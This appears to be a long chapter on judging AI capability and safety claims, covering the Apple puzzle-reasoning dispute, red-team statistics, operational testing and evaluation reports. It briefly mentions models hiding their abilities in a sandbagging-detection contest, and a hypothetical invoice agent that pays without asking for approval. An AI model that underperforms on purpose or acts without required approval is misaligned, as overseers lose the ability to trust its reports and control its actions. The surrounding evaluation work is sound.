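The automated red-teaming system in Khandelwal's *AdversaBench* (2026) recorded a "confirmed failure" for each of its 45 starting prompts. An AI attacker wrote up to five harder versions of each prompt, a small model answered them, and three AI judges voted on whether the answer was wrong. But some prompts made conflicting demands. One asked for a summary in exactly three sentences and also for a detailed explanation. The model wrote several paragraphs, two of the three judges called this a failure, and a fourth AI model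 agreed with them. Many people would have answered the same way. Khandelwal also chose a weak model on purpose and acknowledges that nobody has independently validated the descriptions of correct behaviour, so the 100% failure rate is poor evidence that the model fails reasonable requests.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported a failure that drew far more attention. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer. The researchers used four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces, without changing the rules.

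| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves at size n | Where models had collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 | About 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Make n red and n blue checkers swap sides on a line by sliding or jumping forward | (n + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
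| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Rises roughly in line with n | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack | Rises roughly in line with n | 30 blocks |

Each model gave 25 answers at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens per answer. A simulator replayed the moves, and one wrong move failed the whole answer. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them a solution algorithm barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack generalizable problem-solving ability and may face fundamental barriers. Gary Marcus, a longstanding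 critic of language models, went further in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, adding that a bright seven-year-old can solve the Tower of Hanoi with practice.

The algorithm that the researchers supplied for Hanoi generates the moves directly, while the one for Checker Jumping is a search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends. A model that follows the search has to do much more work than the solution itself takes, so failure on Checker Jumping is weak evidence that a model can't carry out simple instructions.

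### The replies

By 17 June, the Apple paper had drawn several rebuttals, according to Tech Brew (2025). One was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), and Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen was right about the River Crossing puzzle. Six or more pairs can't cross with a boat that holds three people, but the Apple team had tested such cases and scored them as failures.

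Lawsen was less convincing about Hanoi. The argument was that the models understood the solution but could not, or would not, write it all out. At about ten tokens a move, the list of moves takes:

tokens ≈ 10 × (2<sup>n</sup> − 1)

A solution for twelve disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for thirteen takes about 82,000, so the 64,000-token limit rules out only puzzles with thirteen or more disks. But the models were already failing at eight disks, which take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen's earlier draft had put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where the models began to fail, because it assumed that a model must write the whole list of moves again at every step. Lawsen openly corrected the mistake but kept the conclusion, suggesting instead that models wrongly estimate how many tokens they have left and stop early.

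Some answers broke off with a remark about length. But a shortened list should still be correct up to the point where it stops. In an appendix to a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues replied that the lists went wrong long before the end. With ten disks, the first error typically came within the first 100 or so of 1,023 moves. They also reran DeepSeek-R1 without the randomness in its choice of words, and its accuracy collapsed with one fewer disk.

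The models needn't have lost any ability at eight disks for this to happen. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that each extra disk doubles the solution, so small errors compound rapidly. If a model gets each move right with probability q, independently of the others, its chance of finishing is:

P(solved) = q<sup>2<sup>n</sup> − 1</sup>

DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which implies a per-move accuracy, q, of about 99.3%. The same q predicts a success rate of about 43% at seven disks and 3% at nine. At nine disks, a set of 25 attempts would include no successes more than 40% of the time. A constant error rate per move can therefore look like a sudden collapse. This may not be the whole explanation, because Claude sometimes made its first error earlier with twelve disks than with ten.

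Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy from a small number of trials. The models can evidently write the method as code, but they may have memorised it, since such programs are common in textbooks.

### Reruns and newer models

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times per setting. On solvable River Crossing problems, Gemini had little trouble with a boat for two, the size Apple had used for three pairs. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, and it reliably solved the problem for 100 pairs with a boat for four. The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because that problem can be solved without planning. Two couples cross and one couple brings the boat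 back. After 98 such rounds, only two couples remain, and they cross on the 197th trip.

For the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight or more disks, so the length of a single answer can't be the main cause of the failures. But one wrong move could still ruin a run, so errors could add up as they could in a single long answer.

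Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, separated planning from execution by giving models the best strategy and asking for one move per request, without tools. In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's chance of error on any step was at most 8%, low enough for a majority vote over repeated answers to remove most mistakes. In Checker Jumping, o4-mini got a few hard moves wrong more than half the time, and voting confirmed those errors. The researchers then had the model look eight moves ahead wherever its answers disagreed, which raised its success rate from 0% to 76% on the 195-move puzzle with 13 checkers of each colour. Different models mostly found different moves hard, which suggests that the limit isn't built into the puzzle.

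Newer models also succeed on block-stacking problems, as *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports for Gemini 3.0 Pro. But the general pattern reappears in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, where Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) had models work out the next term of a hidden logical formula from the known terms and 32 rows of data.

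| Terms already known | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | Sol, running code | Opus, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

Server errors account for four of Sol's six failures in the last row.

Part of Apple's finding therefore holds up. Without tools, reasoning models become unreliable on long sequences of exact steps, well before they reach their token limit and even when they are given the method. How long a sequence they can manage depends on the model, the task and the harness. The broader conclusion about problem-solving ability doesn't follow, since small errors alone could produce much of the collapse. None of these studies repeats the original Hanoi test on the newest models, so eight disks is not an established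 limit for them.

### Seven checks

The Apple team could have used a short search program to find that six pairs cannot cross. Evaluators can make that check and six others before they count any failure. If the parties decide in advance what counts as a break, they will already have settled some of these questions.

| Question | Answer that undermines the break, and what follows | Answer that supports the break |
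|---|---|---|
| Can the task be solved as given? | It has no solution. The evaluator drops the case, unless the claim covers recognising impossible tasks | A reference solution works |
| Does the failure repeat? | The system fails once in 50 runs. A claim about an average rate probably stands | The system fails in most runs, which is a real weakness on this task |
| Is the task within the stated scope? | It isn't. The claim stands, and the evaluator reports the failure separately as a limit | It is, so the failure counts |
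| Do competent people pass the same changed task? | They fail too. The change may have made the task harder or unclear, and a claim to match people stands | They pass, so the change was fair |
| Did the system have adequate tools and room to answer? | It lacked something that the claim lets it use. The evaluator retests before counting anything | It had everything the claim specifies |
| Is the scorer right? | The scorer rejected a correct answer, as some coding tests do. The failure becomes a pass | Somebody replays the answer and finds the same error |
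| How often does the system fail? | No more often than the claim allows. The claim stands | Reliably more often, so the claim is false at the stated rate |

AI judges that agree with one another don't settle the question about the scorer. Khandelwal's judges agreed 80–87% of the time, but they voted "fail" so often that chance would have produced about as much agreement. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

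κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For one pair of judges, Khandelwal reports observed agreement of 0.867 and chance agreement of 0.873, so κ is about −0.05 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Such a low κ doesn't prove the judges were wrong, because κ is unreliable when almost every verdict is the same. A better check is to mix in answers already known to be correct and count how many the judges fail.

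### Lacking a skill and failing to show it

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what someone knows or can do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. A person who loses track of a sentence with five nested clauses still knows the grammar. Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to AI in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), which is mainly about image recognition. He argues that people and machines may behave differently because of superficial constraints on one of them, and calls for "species-fair" comparisons. To make a comparison fairer, researchers can give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each.

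Some images look like meaningless patterns to people, but a classifier confidently labels them as objects. In an experiment by Zhou and Firestone, people who had to choose from the classifier's labels often picked the same one as the classifier. The original comparison had let people say "that's nothing", an option the classifier never had.

Marcus's seven-year-old has practice and can see the pegs. The models had to write out the moves without seeing a board, and one mistake failed the whole list. A fair comparison would give adults the same text with pencil and paper but no pegs, and mark their lists by the same rule. None of these studies made that comparison. If many adults failed at 255 moves, the models' failure would no longer suggest that they reason worse than people, but it would still refute a claim that they solve eight-disk puzzles reliably.

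One objection to Firestone's approach is that people can use it to excuse any failure as merely a failure of performance. Reliability can also be the skill being tested. A bookkeeper who understands addition but gets one entry in a hundred wrong is a bad bookkeeper. Shojaee and colleagues similarly defend their ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand so the teacher can see what they understand.

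An excuse for a failure can be tested if the person making it names the obstacle and predicts that the system will succeed without it. Lawsen's explanation, that the answers were too long, did badly on this test because Gemini still failed when it wrote only a few moves at a time. Lack of tools did well as an explanation in Koplow and colleagues' experiment. They also let two smaller models solve one step with code, then stopped them from running code on the next. Both models could still see their working program and had three chances to revise, but they fell to near chance, so running the code made the difference.

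Shojaee and colleagues also ask how a model that can't reliably carry out steps by itself could be expected to write complex code. Sol and Opus wrote such code on this task. Testing without tools is still a reasonable way to assess a model working alone, but it can't refute a claim about a system that runs code.

### One failure against "95%" and against "always"

Suppose a developer claims that its model reads the total correctly from 95% of a company's invoices. A tester tries 20 and finds one mistake. If the claim is true, a sample of 20 invoices will contain at least one mistake about 64% of the time, so this result doesn't count against it. In 100 invoices the tester should expect about five mistakes and would find ten or more only 2.8% of the time, so ten would be good evidence that the true rate is below 95%.

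This calculation works only if the tester drew the invoices at random from those the claim covers, rather than searching for difficult ones. Repeat runs on the same invoices also help distinguish a model that misreads any invoice one time in twenty from one that always misreads the 5% that are handwritten. Both models would satisfy the claim, but the second would be useless to a customer with only handwritten invoices.

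Now suppose the developer claims that the model always asks for approval before it pays an invoice. One payment without approval refutes this. The developer may rerun the case 100 times and see no repeat, but a model that skips approval once in a thousand runs would pass all 100 about 90% of the time. The failure therefore doesn't have to recur to count, as long as other people can reach the same verdict from the log. They must be able to confirm that the payment went through, that no approval came first, and that the harness didn't lose the approval message.

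The developer could then claim that the model asks for approval at least 999 times in 1,000, but that claim would need its own evidence. The developer could also add software that blocks unapproved payments, but the result would be a different system that needs a new test.

### Narrowing a claim

After the invoice reader fails on handwriting, its developer can honestly restrict the claim to printed invoices. Anyone can tell whether an invoice is printed before the model reads it, and customers can decide whether the narrower claim is still useful to them. The developer should withdraw the old claim everywhere it appeared in advertising.

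Suppose the model then fails on foreign currencies, and later on faint scans, and the developer excludes each from the claim. Those exclusions may be reasonable. But if the developer then says that the model is accurate on invoices it "can read clearly", the only way to tell whether an invoice is covered is to see whether the model got it right, so no result could refute the claim.

Even a checkable exclusion needs to be tested on new tasks. Suppose a model fails 10 of 100 tasks, and the failures fall by chance across ten equal groups. The two worst groups will typically contain about five of the failures. If the developer drops those groups, the score rises from 90% to about 94%, although the model is no better at the remaining tasks. An evaluator can tell whether the exclusion identified a real weakness only by testing the model on new tasks from the narrower scope.

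Critics also narrow their claims. In their revision, Shojaee and colleagues removed Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. This was largely honest, because they published their reasons and most of the failures they had reported were at smaller sizes. But they explain the River Crossing change by saying that the puzzle's "dynamics shift considerably", which is a strange description because the removed puzzles have no solution. Their general conclusion hardly changed. In the abstract, they cut "crucial" and "true" from the phrase "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities".

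A sceptic can also narrow the claim each time a model succeeds, from "models can't solve Hanoi" to "not without tools" and then to "not without help from a harness". Each version is testable, but a sceptic who then says that any problem a model solves didn't require real reasoning has made the same move as the invoice developer.

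## What surviving the tests is worth, and how to decide

If testers have attacked a claim, checked every apparent failure and confirmed none, the value of that clean result depends on two probabilities:

- **q<sub>1</sub>** is the chance that the test produces a break if the claim is false, which is what Mayo calls severity.
- **q<sub>0</sub>** is the chance that the test produces a break if the claim is true, for example because a faulty task got past the checks.

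A clean result changes the odds that the claim is false as follows:

odds after = odds before × (1 − q<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − q<sub>0</sub>)

The odds that the claim is false are the probability that it is false divided by the probability that it is true. Suppose a reader starts with even odds, which equal 1. With a strong test, where q<sub>1</sub> is 0.9 and q<sub>0</sub> is 0.1, a clean result multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.9, and the chance that the claim is false drops from 50% to 10%. With a weak test, where q<sub>1</sub> is 0.2 and q<sub>0</sub> is 0.1, a clean result multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.9, and the chance drops only to about 47%. A developer could announce either result by saying that independent testers found nothing.

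A break multiplies the odds that the claim is false by q<sub>1</sub>/q<sub>0</sub>. A break in the strong test would raise the chance that the claim is false to 90%, and a break in the weak test would raise it to 67%. A break found by a weak team therefore deserves more attention than the team's failure to find one.

Careful checking of breaks lowers q<sub>0</sub>, which makes a break stronger evidence against a claim but makes a clean result only slightly stronger evidence for it. If the strong test never produced a false break, a clean result would leave a 9.1% chance that the claim is false, instead of 10%. To make a clean result much stronger evidence, testers have to raise q<sub>1</sub>.

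### Where the odds start

Two readers can draw very different conclusions from the same clean result if they started with different odds that the claim was true. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, imagine 10,000 programs, of which 200 are perfect. A series of tests catches 95% of the faulty ones, so about 490 of the 9,800 faulty programs pass along with all 200 perfect ones. A program that passed therefore has only a 29% chance of being perfect (200 out of 690), although a statistician could correctly report "95% confidence" in it.

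In the formula, q<sub>1</sub> is 0.95, q<sub>0</sub> is zero, and the odds that a program is faulty start at 49 to 1. The clean result cuts those odds by a factor of 20, to about 2.5 to 1, so the program is still probably faulty.

Nobody has a base rate like 200 in 10,000 for AI capability claims. An evaluator could look at how a developer's earlier claims turned out, but there may be few of them, and they may concern different abilities. It is more honest to publish the factor by which the test changed the odds and let readers apply it to their own starting odds.

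### Red-teaming and rare harms

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this formula to tests of whether AI models produce harmful answers. The two hypotheses are that the model's risk is elevated and that it is acceptable. The table shows how far a clean result would move a reader who starts at even odds. The rates are Kaur's, and the percentages in the last column follow from the formula.

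| Test | q<sub>1</sub> | q<sub>0</sub> | Chance of elevated risk after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% per prompt | 0.05% per prompt | 44% |
| One campaign that separates safe models from unsafe ones | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| One campaign that breaks nearly every model | 90% | 85% | 40% |
| Five campaigns that break nearly every model | 90% | 85% | 12% |

In a campaign, testers adapt each attack to the results of the last. Two of the campaigns in the table have the same attack success rate against unsafe models, but one provides much better evidence because it seldom succeeds against safe models. Kaur therefore considers the attack success rate the wrong measure of a test. By the formula, the two kinds of campaign differ by a factor of about five per campaign when evidence is measured on a logarithmic scale, although a caption in the paper gives the difference as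 two orders of magnitude.

An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial requires someone to start again without the first expert's notes. A developer who counts the 100 prompts as 100 trials will greatly overstate the evidence.

For fixed prompts, the number needed grows as the harm gets rarer. These are Kaur's figures for distinguishing a given rate of harm from half that rate:

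| Harmful answers if risk is elevated | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for both purposes in the top row but for neither in the other rows. If the practical limit is 100,000 prompts, as Kaur assumes, no set of fixed prompts could even halve the odds in the bottom row. Defining acceptable risk as "half the rate" makes these numbers somewhat larger. If it meant almost no harmful answers, testers would need about half as many prompts, but existing sets would still be far too small for the rarest harms.

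A clean result can be stronger evidence than a failure. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers at an elevated rate of 1 in 100, a tester should expect about five from 520 prompts, so seeing none is strong evidence of safety. Even seeing one would favour the hypothesis that the model is safer. If the elevated rate is below about 1 in 750, a single harmful answer is stronger evidence than a clean result.

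The campaign rates in Kaur's single-author paper are illustrations, not measurements of any real team. The harm rates are also assumptions, and Kaur calls the mathematics elementary. The paper is useful for showing which numbers a red team would have to report, but not for judging what a particular red team's clean result was worth.

### Measuring the testers with planted flaws

To estimate q<sub>1</sub>, an evaluator can run the test where the claim is known to be false and count how often it finds a break. Kaur calls for a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability in question, and says that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them. To estimate q<sub>0</sub>, the evaluator can run the test on a system for which the claim is known to be true and count the false breaks. If no such system exists, it is cautious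 to guess high, because a higher q<sub>0</sub> makes a clean result weaker evidence for the claim.

The sandbagging contest run by Taylor and colleagues provides both kinds of control on a tiny scale. In its first phase, the testers flagged one of the two models that were hiding abilities and all three honest ones. Five models are too few to establish a rate, but taken at face value, q<sub>0</sub> was higher than q<sub>1</sub>, so a model that this team cleared would have deserved more suspicion than it did before the test.

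When the testers are looking for faults in the measurement itself, somebody can plant the faults. Suppose a colleague hides 20 flaws in a benchmark's tasks and harness, such as a solution left in a folder or a scorer that accepts an empty file. The testers, who don't know where these are, find 15 of them and also find 6 real flaws. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, then:

estimated real flaws = 6 ÷ (15/20) = 8

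About two real flaws probably remain. This estimate is rough, because a team that found 15 of 20 might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 51% to 91%. That range alone puts the total number of real flaws, including the six already found, between roughly 7 and 12. Luck in finding those six adds further uncertainty.

The 75% detection rate also estimates q<sub>1</sub> for a claim whose score depends on one such flaw. Suppose the same team examines another benchmark and finds nothing. If q<sub>0</sub> is 0.1, the chance that the claim is false falls from 50% to about 22%.

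Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. The colleague can plant only known kinds of flaw, and the testers are looking for the same kinds. Testers may also search harder than usual when they know there is something to find. Bertolino and Strigini think planted faults can be realistic in small programs, but they distrust the method for complex software. Their reason is that people usually plant small changes in single lines, whereas many real failures in mature systems come from mismatches between parts of the program. Real faults can also hide one another.

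If testers find 75% of the planted flaws and six real ones, applying the same rate to real flaws implies that only two remain undiscovered. But if they actually find just 40% of real flaws, there are about 15 in total and nine remain. An evaluator can reduce this error by planting flaws copied from past incidents that took people a long time to notice, as long as the testers haven't read about them. Even then, it is best to treat the measured rate as an upper limit on the share of real flaws the testers find.

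### How often the system fails in use

To estimate how often customers will see a failure, testers need operational testing, on cases drawn at random from actual use. If n independent cases produce no failures, the highest failure rate p that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, satisfies:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

For large n, this gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the invoice reader gets 300 randomly chosen invoices right, its error rate is probably below 1%. Testing 59 invoices without an error is enough to support a claim of 95% accuracy. If the testers had planned a larger sample and found one error, the bound would be about 4.7/n, so they would need about 95 invoices to support the same claim.

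A 95% confidence level does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, so the warning about Bertolino and Strigini's 10,000 programs also applies here. The calculation also depends on several conditions that AI tests often fail to meet.

**The cases must be independent.** Many benchmarks contain groups of similar prompts written from one template, and a model that handles one will probably handle the rest. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing n by:

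1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average size of a group and ρ is how strongly results within a group agree, from 0 to 1. With groups of ten and a ρ of 0.1, 520 prompts give about as much information as 274 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from about 0.6% to 1.1%, although Kaur warns that this substitution is only approximate.

**The cases must resemble actual use.** Kaur compared AdvBench and the similar HarmBench with 9,089 questions that real users had asked chatbots. The benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the users' questions. A run with no failures on AdvBench therefore puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for prompts like AdvBench's. The comparison used ordinary conversations, so it doesn't prove that the benchmark prompts differ from a real attacker's.

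**The scorer must detect failures.** If an automated scorer detects only 80% of failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n cases with no detected failures rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8n). If it always misses one kind of failure, running more cases won't reveal that kind.

### Failure rates too low to test

Safety engineers sometimes need failure rates far below 1%. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider aircraft software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. At that rate, the software would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies would still wait an average of 114 years to see a failure. By the rule of three, they would need about three times as long without a failure to show the rate at 95% confidence.

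Engineers can try to shorten this by fixing each fault they find, recording how the failure rate falls, and projecting the trend. Butler and Finelli did this with data on six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. On that trend, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second.

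They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. Software that handles one input a month, and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, would need only about 16 days of testing. Some AI systems might qualify, such as one that reviews a single large contract each month. Testers would still need enough realistic contracts, and checking each answer could take much longer than producing it.

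Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* why further testing brings smaller and smaller gains. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the remaining ones are harder to find, and removing one improves the program less. In a military command and control system, testers ran the software almost 12 times as long to raise the average time between failures by a factor of 3.6. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

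The limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence and how much confidence people want. Readers often cite Littlewood and Strigini for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, but in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they deny having set one. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in all. Cheap computing has made very long tests possible, so doubts about the harness and the scorer now often matter more than the number of cases.

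Most AI capability claims concern much higher failure rates, so a few hundred or a few thousand cases are enough to test them. Claims about catastrophic misuse require far more. To show that a model gives real help with a weapon in fewer than one in 10 million conversations, testers would need about 30 million representative conversations without a failure. A popular service could collect that many, but only after release, and the result would be undermined if the judge missed a single failure. Testers therefore need other support for such a claim, such as evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, although this has the same difficulties as any claim of inability.

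### Seeking failures or waiting for them

Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, ask which method leaves a program more reliable once programmers have fixed everything it found. They call the search for failures "debug testing". In one of their models, a program has several separate weaknesses. Weakness i causes a failure in a share u<sub>i</sub> of actual uses, and a tester who is seeking failures hits it with probability d<sub>i</sub> per test. After T tests, the expected failure rates in use are:

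- after seeking failures: Σ u<sub>i</sub>(1 − d<sub>i</sub>)<sup>T</sup>
- after operational testing: Σ u<sub>i</sub>(1 − u<sub>i</sub>)<sup>T</sup>

The only difference is that in operational testing, the chance of hitting a weakness is its frequency in use.

The invoice reader can illustrate when each method does better, using 100 tests in each of two cases. In the first case, its only weakness is that it pays credit notes as if they were bills. Credit notes are 0.1% of the invoices, but experienced testers suspect the problem and include a credit note in one of every ten tests. In the second case, it misreads discounts printed on the second page. This affects 2% of invoices, but nobody suspects it, so testers who seek failures hit it only once in 1,000 tests. It also has 20 rare weaknesses, such as failing on upside-down scans in Greek. Each affects one invoice in 100,000, and failure-seeking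 testers have a 2% chance per test of hitting each one.

| | Credit notes | Discounts and 20 exotic weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate before testing | 0.1% | 2.02% |
| After seeking failures | Almost zero | 1.81% |
| After operational testing | 0.09% | 0.29% |

In the second case, the testers who seek failures find about 17 weaknesses on average, but customers hardly notice the improvement. The operational testers will probably find only the weakness about discounts, but that one causes nearly all the trouble. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare", because testing seems to go well but does almost no good.

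Which method is better can also change as testing continues. In one of their examples, seeking failures gives the more reliable program after 400 tests, the two methods are equal at about 1,318, and operational testing is much better after 10,000. In another, the result of seeking failures depends on how good the testers' intuition is. They try to bring a failure rate of 1.5% down to 1% with six tests. If they are certain to find each of the five small weaknesses, they always succeed. If they have a 50% chance of finding each one, they reach the target only 4% of the time, compared with 6% for operational testing.

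Pizza and Strigini (1998), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, add that the average result can mislead a buyer, who gets only one program. They compare two hypothetical methods. The first leaves programs with an average failure rate of 1%, but 4% of them fail more than 2.5% of the time. The second leaves an average of 1.5%, but fewer than one program in 1,000 exceeds 2.5%. A buyer who can't tolerate a rate above 2.5% should choose the second method, despite its worse average. Their models generally favour operational testing more than earlier studies did.

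These results come from models rather than measurements of real projects. Frankl and colleagues assume that testers notice every failure and that every repair works. That is optimistic for software and more so for AI models, because retraining to remove one fault may affect anything else. They also measure a weakness only by how often it causes a failure, ignoring how much damage it does. If one of the exotic invoices lets a fraudster collect $1 million, finding it could matter more than the discounts. Attackers also make rare cases common, because a fraudster who learns what works will send only that kind of invoice.

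Seeking failures can produce a better program than operational testing does, but a developer who finds and fixes 17 weaknesses this way still has no defensible estimate of the remaining failure rate, which operational testing would provide.

A claim about a rate needs both a random sample and a separate search for failures. To test the claim that a model "reads 95% of this company's invoices correctly", testers should draw a random sample of recent invoices. If those invoices are newer than the model and never left the company, this also rules out contamination. Testers should then look for rare but expensive mistakes, and for groups of invoices on which the model always fails.

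### When more testing costs more than it saves

An evaluator can decide how much evidence is enough by comparing how bad the two possible mistakes would be. If accepting a false claim is L times as bad as refusing a true one, accepting is the better choice when the odds that the claim is false are at most 1/L. Kaur uses this rule for decisions to release a model.

Suppose a regulator considers a wrong acceptance 100 times as bad as a wrong refusal, and starts at even odds that the claim is false. Clean results must then reduce those odds to 1/100 or less. With the strong test (0.9 and 0.1), each clean campaign multiplies the odds by 1/9, so the regulator needs three. With the weak test (0.2 and 0.1), it needs 40. Forty campaigns by teams with the same ideas also wouldn't be independent, so hiring a better team is usually cheaper.

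A company can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop testing. Suppose that accepting a false claim would cost it $2 million, refusing a true one would cost $200,000 in delay, and each strong campaign costs $30,000. The company started at even odds that the claim was true.

| Clean campaigns so far | Chance that the claim is false | Best choice now, with its expected loss | Expected loss after one more campaign | Saved by the extra campaign |
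|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | Refuse: $180,000 | $38,000 | $142,000 |
| Two | 1.2% | Accept: about $24,400 | About $22,200 | About $2,200 |

The company should pay for a second campaign but not a third. The first campaign alone saved nothing, because the company would have refused the claim whether or not the testers found a break. A company in this position that can afford only one campaign should spend the money on something else.

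Nobody will know these costs and probabilities exactly, so an evaluator can repeat the calculation with less favourable figures and see whether the decision changes. This is easier to do before testing, when neither side knows which figures will help it. *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software* (Schneidewind, 1997) describes a more formal version for the Space Shuttle's flight software. That version combined safety criteria, risk analysis and reliability predictions with rules for when to stop testing.

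It is always wrong to keep restarting a test until a run comes out clean. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure. If the developer runs the test ten times, making repairs that fix nothing after each failed run, the chance of at least one clean run is about 40%. The evaluator must therefore report every run, including the failed runs that led to repairs.

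Testing can stop earlier if someone confirms a counterexample to a claim that allows no exceptions. Further tests might help the developer find out how far the problem extends, but they can't make the claim true.

### The four verdicts

| Verdict | When to give it | Example with the invoice reader |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Testers confirmed no break, the tests would probably have found one, and any rate in the claim has support from operational testing | 300 random invoices contain 4 errors, and a strong search finds no group that the model always misreads |
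| Accept a narrower claim | Testers confirmed a break in part of the scope that anyone can recognise beforehand, and the rest passed on new cases | The model fails on handwriting and passes a new test on printed invoices |
| Suspend judgment | The tests could easily have missed a break, or nobody has settled whether a reported break is real | The developer provided 20 invoices of its own choosing, and the model read them all |
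| Reject | Testers confirmed a break that the claim doesn't allow, and the claimant won't narrow the claim or can't do so usefully | The model is said to always ask before paying, and the log shows a payment without approval |

Rejecting a claim doesn't mean accepting its opposite. An invoice reader that was claimed to be 95% accurate may still be worth buying if tests show it is 90% accurate.

Evaluators will probably face the most pressure when they suspend judgment, because a customer or a regulator wants an answer. They can leave the verdict open and still advise on what to do. If wrongly accepting the claim would do much more harm than wrongly rejecting it, the customer should act as if the claim were false until somebody runs a better test. For a claim that a model can't help with a cyberattack, that means putting safeguards in place as if it could. If wrongly accepting the claim would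 do little harm and be easy to reverse, the customer can try the product under supervision while collecting operational data.

### What the report must contain

A reader should be able to disagree with the verdict using only the evaluator's report. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) requires a dependability claim to be explicit, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. For an AI claim, the evaluator should provide:

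- the claim word for word, with the model version, harness, conditions and rate, and any narrower version that replaced it
- the names of the testers, who paid them, what they could see, and whether the developer could change or block the report
- each rival explanation considered, how the testers attacked it, how long they spent, and what happened, including attacks that failed
- the number of independent trials, the number of failures, and how the testers chose the cases
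- the estimates of q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>0</sub>, the planted flaws or control models behind them, and the scorer's own error rate
- every confirmed break, with enough detail for someone else to reproduce it, and every apparent break that the testers dismissed, with the reason
- the verdict, its date, and the changes that would require a new test

Even the number of failures can be unclear if the evaluator doesn't say what counts as a trial. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which said the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but reported only the number of prompts that failed. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produce a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is what users would experience. In a preliminary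 review of nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numerator and denominator for a rate of harm.

If the testers have no estimate of q<sub>1</sub>, the evaluator should say so. The report's list of attacks can still be useful, but readers can't tell how strongly "no break found" supports the claim.

### When a change requires a new test

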